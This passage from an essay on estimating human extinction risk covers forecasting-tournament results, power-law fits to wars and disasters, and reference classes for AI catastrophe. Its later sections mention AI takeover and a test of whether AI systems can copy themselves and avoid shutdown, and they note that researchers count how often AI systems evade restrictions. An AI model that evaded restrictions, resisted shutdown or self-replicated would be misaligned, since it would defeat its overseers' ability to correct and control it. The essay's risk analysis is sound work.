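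Estimates of small probabilities also depend on the format in which people give them. In a public survey accompanying the tournament, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 10 million, gave probabilities of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker among tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject. Another commenter replied that a millionfold effect could be much smaller among participants and still matter.

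By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute compared each person's accuracy on those questions with their view of the long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so a person's accuracy up to 2025 was almost no help in predicting whether they expected humanity to survive the century.

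This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the participants differed very little in accuracy. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap chance could easily have produced. If every pupil in a class scores between 68 and 70 in an exam, the marks won't predict who becomes a doctor, even if ability matters a lot. The tournament could distinguish skilled forecasters from unskilled ones, since members of the public did 1.82 standard deviations worse than the participants, but it could not rank the participants by skill.

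The questions may also have been a poor test of skill at forecasting extinction. Individual participants could not beat a rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend, much as the famine analysts barely beat a copy of the last map. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that move slowly. Someone who always expects little change will score well on such questions. The same habit produces a low estimate of extinction risk, which will look correct in every year before an extinction.

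### The AI results nobody expected

AI was where that habit failed. The answered questions included four about AI capabilities, and both groups gave low odds to what happened.

| What AI systems achieved | Chance experts gave it | Chance superforecasters gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
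| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' forecasts. That overstates their advantage, because all four results had the same cause, the rapid improvement of language models. Counting only the Olympiad, where the gap was widest, gives 3.7 to 1. The superforecasters were closer on green technology, though both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

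Forecasts of AI progress over a single year have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the best model scored 40.7% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, compared with a median forecast of 40%. The largest error was on a cybersecurity test, where models beat the forecast by 20 percentage points.

Superforecasters were much more sceptical than experts about AI progress in 2022, but by 2026 they expected it slightly sooner. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks, with 80% success, by 2028. The median expert said 2030 and the public 2037. For AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical job, superforecasters gave 2047 and experts 2050,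 assuming it arrives this century.

An expert who foresaw the Olympiad result has earned some trust about how fast AI will improve. Whether that trust should extend to extinction depends on whether the two sides disagree about speed. In a follow-up project in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports that the worried group ended with a median probability of 20% for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 (extinction or a collapse lasting a million years), and the sceptics with 0.12%. Yet both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The worried group put the probability at 88% and the sceptics at 90%.

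The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics doubted that AI systems would commonly develop goals that could lead to extinction, and thought that killing every human would remain difficult. Benchmark scores do not settle either point. The two groups looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring them closer, but the answer to one of the best they found would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

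Most of those questions will have answers in 2030, and so will the next batch from the tournament. The institute doesn't say how much a forecaster's accuracy about 2030 should increase trust in their forecasts for 2100. A good record would count for more if it came from questions about AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend, because the two sides disagree about those questions for the same reasons they disagree about extinction.

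### From one per cent of humanity to all of it

The argument from frequency does not, at first, rely on anyone's judgement. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* (2023), the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour. He found 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within ten years, a rate of about 2% a year. For events that killed 10%, the rate was about 0.2% a year.

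These two numbers fit the rule that disasters ten times as deadly are ten times as rare. If the annual rate of 0.2% continues, the chance of at least one such disaster between 2022 and 2100 is 1 − 0.998^78, or about 14%. The tournament's catastrophe question used the same 10% threshold, and its answers were 9% and 20%, so the historical rate and the forecasters' judgement roughly agree for catastrophe.

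Steinhardt stopped at 10%, but the rule can be extended. If a disaster that kills everyone is another ten times rarer, its rate is 0.02% a year, or 1 in 5,000. That adds up to about 1.5% by 2100, which is close to the superforecasters' 1% and might be taken as confirmation.

But the rule can't have held for most of human history. At 1 in 5,000 a year, our species would have had less than one chance in 100 quadrillion of lasting 200,000 years, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the same record of survival to put the natural risk below 1 in 14,000 a year. Either the probability falls faster than the rule predicts as death tolls approach the whole population, or recent centuries have been more dangerous than the Stone Age, or both. Stone Age people lived in scattered bands, so epidemics could not spread round the world, and they had no armies.

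The rule also fails for milder disasters. It predicts a disaster killing 0.1% of humanity once every five years, but Steinhardt counted fewer than one a decade. Chroniclers may have missed many of the smaller ones, or the curve may have a different shape. He suspects reporting bias elsewhere in the data, since the number of recorded catastrophes jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even for famines.

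### Two ways to draw the end of the curve

A rule of this kind is a power law, and many sorts of disaster seem to follow one. The chance that an event is more severe than s falls as s grows:

P(S > s) = k × s^(−α)

Steinhardt's rule has an α of 1. A smaller α makes giant events less rare. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), the economist Robin Hanson quotes published values of 1.4 for deaths in terrorist attacks and 0.41 for deaths in wars. With an α of 0.41, a war ten times as deadly is only about 2.6 times as rare, so we should expect most war deaths to come from the few largest wars.

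Hanson then extended the curve for wars to the point where nobody is left. No war has killed most of humanity, so he tried two guesses about how the curve ends.

His hard ending assumes that a disaster's strength alone decides who dies, so any disaster strong enough to kill 8 billion people causes extinction. This gives an extinction risk of roughly 1 in 1,000 a year.

His soft ending assumes that people vary in how well they can resist, because some are healthier, richer, better defended or further away. If S is the strength of the disaster, T the total population and D the number who die, then

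1/D = 1/S + 1/T

A disaster with a strength of 8 billion would kill half of today's 8 billion people, and one ten times as strong would still leave about 730 million alive. Hanson assumed that humanity needs at least 100 survivors close together, and the chance of a disaster that leaves fewer is about 1 in 500,000 a year. The chance of killing everyone outright is below 1 in 3 million.

Hanson's two versions fit past wars equally well, so those wars can't be used to choose between them. The hard ending gives about a 7.5% chance of extinction by 2100 and the soft ending about 0.016%, so the guess about how the curve ends changes the estimate nearly five-hundredfold.

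Evidence about survivors helps a little. *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* estimates that extinction becomes more likely than not only when a catastrophe kills more than 99.9% of people, leaving up to 8 million alive. That is many more than Hanson's 100 because the estimate allows for later shocks and for groups that avoid one another out of fear of disease. This makes the hard ending look too pessimistic for wars and plagues, since some people are always on islands or at sea.

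### How far the war data reach

Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested the power law on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. It fitted the 51 largest wars well. The fitted curve implies a 43% chance, over any 100 years, of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War (16.6 million).

Clauset shows why such curves mislead by imagining that the heights of Americans followed a power law with the same average as now. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone measuring people in a queue would see long runs of tiny ones and might conclude that giants did not exist. A long quiet period in the record of wars is similarly weak evidence that the risk of war has fallen. Most of Clauset's simulations, which kept that risk constant, included a stretch at least as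 peaceful as the decades after 1945. The peace would have to last about another century to show that the world had become safer.

The largest events are rare, so there are few points for estimating the end of the curve, which is the part that matters for extinction. Extending Clauset's line to a war with 8 billion battle deaths, some 480 times as many as in 1939–45, gives one such war in about 4,000 years. Varying the slope by his stated error gives a range of about 2,700 to 6,500 years. That range is narrow only because it assumes a straight line, and the line must bend somewhere because the world has never had 8 billion soldiers.

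Vasco Grilo's *Can a conflict cause human extinction? Yet again, not on priors* (2024) shows how much an estimate of extinction risk depends on the choice of curve. Grilo took estimates of deaths in conflict for every year from 1400 to 2000 and fitted 111 kinds of curve to the worst tenth of those years. Half of the curves gave a zero annual chance of extinction, and one in twenty gave about 5% or more.

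Grilo rejected the 5% a year because humanity would have had almost no chance of surviving 600 years of it. This argument uses humanity's survival as evidence, so someone who conditions on survival could not make it. He preferred power laws fitted to the very worst years, because the number of deaths falls off quickly there. Fitting one to the worst 32 years gives a chance of about 1 in 100 billion a year. Stephen Clare's estimate, which Grilo cites, also came from a power law fitted to war deaths, but it is about 1 in 8,000 a year.

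Even in the worst year in Grilo's data, just under 1% of humanity was killed. Extinction would kill about a hundred times that share. Grilo had also already adjusted the older figures upwards on the advice of Peter Brecke, who collected them and called his own suggested corrections barely better than a wild guess. Both estimates are careful calculations from thin data, and I doubt anybody should rely much on the difference between them.

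### Choosing a class for AI

None of these curves includes a disaster caused by AI. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff tried to work around this by identifying kinds of events that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble and measuring how often each had ended in disaster. His estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

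| What superhuman AI might resemble | What Freitas-Groff measured | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | chance that they kill everyone | 0.005% |
| AI systems so far | chance that one kills 8 billion people | 0.07% |
| Consumer products | share with a serious defect | 2.3% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | chance that the next one causes extinction | 3.9% |
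| A newly capable species | share of other species it wipes out | 6.7% |

The row for inventions most resembles the tally of failed predictions, because none of the inventions killed everyone. Freitas-Groff started from a standard neutral belief about the unknown rate. Under that belief, after n inventions that didn't kill everyone, the chance that the next one will is 0.5 ÷ (n + 1). His estimates range from 0.6% (about 80 inventions) to 6% (about seven), depending on whether he counts inventions individually or by category. He acknowledges that the estimates depend heavily on the starting belief, since nobody has ever observed a human extinction.

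The last row is different because people can observe the extinction of other species. Mammoths left no record of their own, but humans have found their bones. According to Steinhardt, roughly 34% of mammal species died out between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, compared with about 4% expected at the usual rate. Human hunting was probably the main cause outside the islands. Losses were lightest in Africa, where animals had evolved alongside humans.

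This record includes both species that survived the arrival of humans and species that did not. The worried group in the 2023 project started from this comparison, while the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. It isn't obvious that AI's relation to humans is like humans' relation to mammoths. Even if it is, the average depends on how it is calculated. Freitas-Groff also averages the same figures using the geometric mean, which gives 0.5% instead of 6.7%.

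Critics call this sort of exercise "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps offering its favourite comparison. Freitas-Groff answers that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that it helps to see which ones people must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. He thinks the results make AI worth worrying about, but that most of them don't support a probability of doom above one half.

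### New causes and small failures

A more basic objection is that extinction by a new cause would differ from familiar disasters in kind, not just in size. A bigger war has more soldiers and more bombs, but a takeover by AI systems would work in some other way, and the death toll of the Thirty Years' War is no evidence of how. Thomas, who thinks survival is good evidence about volcanoes, also says that there is little to go on for a new kind of catastrophe.

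Steinhardt answers by comparing the mechanisms behind disasters. Technology alone has never killed 1% of humanity within a decade, so AI being a new technology is little reason to move far from the historical rate. But he found that the deadliest disasters either began on a global scale or had some way to reach it. Epidemics copy themselves and armies coordinate, and AI systems can do both. He therefore started from a 5% chance, over 25 years, of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, and added 10 percentage points for AI.

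The comparison also suggests where the old curves might fail. Most predators don't wipe out their prey, because they starve when prey become scarce. Most diseases don't wipe out their hosts either, because a disease that kills too many runs out of hosts to infect. The exceptions are predators with other food and germs that can live in another species. AI systems now depend on people to run power stations and chip factories. If that changed, the limit on most predators and diseases would not apply to them.

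Smaller failures are a better guide to extinction risk than larger disasters if they share the cause that extinction would have. The sceptics in the 2023 project said that theoretical arguments rarely changed their views, but that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would. One of their best test questions was whether the evaluation group METR, or a similar body, would find by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves without help and avoid shutdown.

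In an example from the project's report, a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the chance of such a finding at 20%. The sceptic's estimate of catastrophe would rise to 3.4% if the finding were made and fall to 0.4% if it weren't. Either result would be useful, although neither would bring the sceptic into agreement with someone who began at 25%.

Evidence of this kind is most useful when a theory connects the small failure to the large one. In 1942 physicists in Chicago stacked layers of graphite and uranium to build the first nuclear reactor. They counted neutrons as the pile grew and predicted which layer would start a self-sustaining chain reaction. The record of earlier piles would have misled them, because none had sustained one. Researchers can count how often an AI system evades a restriction, but no accepted theory converts that count into a chance of extinction. The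 sceptics want to see more failures before they trust the theory, and the worried group fears that the failures that would convince the sceptics may come too late to be useful.
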